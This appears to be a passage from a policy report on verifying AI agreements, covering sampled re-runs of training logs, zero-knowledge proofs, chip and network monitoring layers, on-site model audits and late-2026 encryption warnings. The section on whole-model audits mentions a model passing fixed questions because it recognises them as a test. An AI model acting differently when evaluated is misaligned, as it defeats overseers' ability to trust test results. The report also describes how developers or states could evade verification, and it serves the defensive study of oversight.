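But a hash does not show that a record is true. A developer could file the hash of a harmless model and sell a different one, or write a false log and hash that. The authority needs inspectors or protected chips to connect a hash to the model customers use.

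### Re-running samples of a training log

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test the log itself in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind language model.) AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep records that explained how training had produced each snapshot, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could collect thousands of unmonitored ones. Later work on checking AI agreements, including both studies above, draws on this proposal.

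Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, so a developer can divide the training log into segments, save a copy of the weights at the start and end of each one, and file the hashes of all the copies. An inspector then picks some segments at random, repeats the calculation using the starting copy and the training data, and checks that the result matches the ending copy. The inspector learns whether those segments are genuine without seeing the others.

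Suppose a very long log has 2 per cent false segments. The chance that one randomly chosen segment is genuine is 98 per cent, and the chance that 150 of them are all genuine is:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 4.8 per cent

Checking 150 segments therefore finds at least one false segment with a probability of about 95 per cent. If the log has 10,000 segments, the inspector repeats only 1.5 per cent of the training. The number of checks needed depends on the share of the log that is false, but hardly on the log's length.

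| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 150 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.95% | 59 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |

Sampling is likely to catch a developer that has disguised a large part of a training run, but it can easily miss a small amount of forbidden data. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and think their methods could verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. The inspector must also choose the segments after the developer has filed the hashes, or the developer could falsify all the others.

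Repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because AI chips add numbers in varying orders and round the results, so two honest runs of the same step can differ slightly. An inspector has to tolerate small differences, which a cheating developer may be able to exploit. A developer might also invent data and code that reproduce the right numbers but aren't what it used. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as another open problem. The developer would also have to store and guard the saved copies of its model, and ten thousand copies of a one-terabyte model take up 10 petabytes.

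Any computer that repeats the training has access to the weights and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating it in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which they say would be hard to achieve. An inspector could use the developer's own computers instead, but would then have to trust them.

Sampling the log cannot reveal a training run that the developer left out of it. Inspectors would therefore compare the total computation in the log with the most the chips could have done. If the log accounts for 95 per cent of the work that a 20,000-chip data centre could have performed, the gap is equivalent to 1,000 chips working all the time. At a site with 200,000 chips, the same percentage gap is equivalent to 10,000 chips, which is enough for a substantial secret project. Some of the gap will be genuine idle time, so inspectors' estimates have to become more precise as data centres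 grow.

### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985. To use one, an AI developer would file the hash of its weights and then run the model on the authority's question. It would return the answer with a proof that the model with that hash produced it. The authority could check the proof on an ordinary computer, usually within seconds.

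With a mathematical proof, the weights stay hidden, and both sides need to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not a chipmaker, a guard or an inspector. The proof does not show that the authority asked good questions, and the authority still needs some way to know that customers receive the model the proof covers.

Zero-knowledge proofs are slow to generate. A 2025 prototype called *zkGPT* took a little under 25 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A 2024 system, *zkLLM*, took up to 15 minutes for a 13-billion-weight model that normally answers in seconds.

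Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. In 2024 the *Kaizen* system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, proving one step for a model with a trillion weights would take nearly three years, and a full training run has many thousands of steps. Better methods and specialised machines may greatly reduce this time, and proving one small part of a calculation is already practical, but for now zero-knowledge proofs cannot replace inspectors at a frontier developer.

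### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues combine several of these methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. A developer or state could cheat by lying about what it did with its declared chips, by describing a forbidden activity truthfully and hoping that nobody notices, by using declared chips for undeclared work, or by hiding a whole data centre. A layer needs a method for catching each kind of cheating.

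| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Distrust of suppliers, and insecure chips that owners may have to replace |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
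| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and secure computers re-run samples | Unsolved technical problems, and a probable need for trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a narrow, non-public channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie successfully |
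| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of cheating that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would detect false logs, forbidden activities and undeclared work 90 per cent of the time, but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, the state would build the hidden data centre and face about a 20 per cent risk of being caught. Better hashes or protected chips at known sites would not raise that risk. A treaty could therefore fail if its members spent heavily on protecting developers' secrets at declared sites but neglected the search for undeclared ones.

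Scher and Thiergart describe methods that would reveal even less to an authority. One limits how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. They could still run a model that answers users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but could not efficiently work with thousands of other chips on a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment, but not the code or the weights.

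Scher and Thiergart also discuss attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with. If someone tampered with the processor, its enclosure could destroy the chip. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power-meter readings alone could show what kind of work a chip is doing when a well-funded state is trying to disguise it. Baker and colleagues would use the readings mainly to estimate how much work the chips did in total, and would check what that work was by re-running samples of it. Estimating the total is easier, but it still requires a reliable way to convert power use into an amount of computing.

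The studies largely agree that much of the technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they review need years of research, but that inspections could often stand in for missing technology if governments were willing to allow them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until engineers make substantial progress. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. Their study is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. Neither study reports a trial of a complete system at a frontier data centre.

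The verification layers that governments could use soonest do the least to hide secrets. An employee who reports a forbidden training run may also know the training method, and may bring documents to prove the claim. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblowing channels to be narrow and private. Protecting the disclosed information then depends on the same legal duties and trusted officials as protecting any other confidential file.

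### When a check needs the whole model

Some evaluators object that sealed boxes and short answers aren't enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. An evaluator who can see inside a model can examine its internal signals, find inputs that defeat its safeguards more efficiently, and retrain it to see whether a dangerous skill returns. A model might pass a fixed list of questions because it recognises them as a test, or because the evaluator worded them badly. To find out, the evaluator usually has to follow up an odd result with a new test, which a program that both sides approved weeks earlier may not allow.

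Casper and colleagues answer the security concern with technical, physical and legal safeguards, including having evaluators work at the developer's site. Evaluators can bring their own tools, run them on the developer's machines and leave with a report. The developer can check the tools and outgoing files for weights.

This seems to suit an authority regulating a domestic developer. It is costly, because retraining a large model uses many expensive chips and the developer's engineers may have to help. Evaluators may need weeks on site for long studies, instead of the four days that chemical inspectors get.

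This answer is much weaker between rival states. The United States would be very unlikely to let a Chinese evaluator retrain an unreleased American model, even in a guarded room in California. Baker and colleagues say that open-ended testing by people poses more confidentiality problems than running a fixed program, and suggest that AI agents might do this testing inside protected hardware. Scher and Thiergart similarly imagine an AI evaluator, trusted by both governments, that would examine the model and report only its conclusion. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the evaluator, and neither study treats this problem as solved.

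### The encryption warnings of late 2026

Authorities will still hold some files, which depend on encryption. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. These "post-quantum" standards are designed to resist quantum computers, experimental machines that could eventually break much of the older encryption. Unreleased Claude models had helped to find a quantum method that beats the known attacks, but only for keys far larger than those in use. *'A complete nothingburger'* (The Block, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

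The Cryptography Incident Review Group's independent *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needs far more computation against current standards than older attacks, which are already far from practical. But the group expected attacks to improve. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics.

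Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies warned in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). In a separate statement the same day, the NSA described a significant threat and urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to upgrade faster. Reuters could not reconcile the two descriptions, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026).

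The agencies did not say what the companies had found. It may not have been Anthropic's lattice work, since the NSA referred to several companies and left the lattice standards in place. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something serious but could not give details. Germany's cybersecurity agency only declined to rule out that AI might undermine current encryption, though The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reported it as saying that AI might do so. None of these statements shows that anyone can now read a well-encrypted file.

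In this episode, companies gave a government sensitive findings in confidence. Anthropic had shared its results with some outside cryptographers by 16 November, two weeks before publication, and rumours spread in the meantime that AI had broken RSA, a system that protects much of the internet. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who saw the papers early, criticised Anthropic for letting the fear grow. The delay gave experts time to check the work, but the rumours that spread during it were more alarming than the findings.

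For disclosed AI data, the greater concern is that a thief may copy encrypted files now and wait until they can be decrypted. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this strategy "Harvest Now Decrypt Later", and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to do this. Suppose a developer sends an authority a report in 2027 that will remain dangerous for 15 years. Somebody who records the transfer has until 2042 to break the encryption. If the authority upgrades its systems in 2030, the US deadline for moving the most important systems to new methods of exchanging keys, the 2027 recording will still be protected only by the old method.

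The risk from quantum computers depends on how long the material stays sensitive and how the authority encrypts it. Files are usually more exposed in transit than in storage, because links between organisations tend to rely on public-key encryption, which quantum computers threaten most. Storage systems mostly use shared-key ciphers, which are much harder for quantum computers to break, but these systems can also be vulnerable if they protect the shared keys with older public-key methods.

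Confidential checks would also need upgrading. Protected chips sign their results digitally, and many of these signatures use older public-key methods, so someone who broke them with a quantum computer could forge a passing test. Known quantum attacks weaken hashes much less.

The NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately. An authority could also send its most sensitive questions to the developer's site and ask for only the answers, which would leave much less to intercept.
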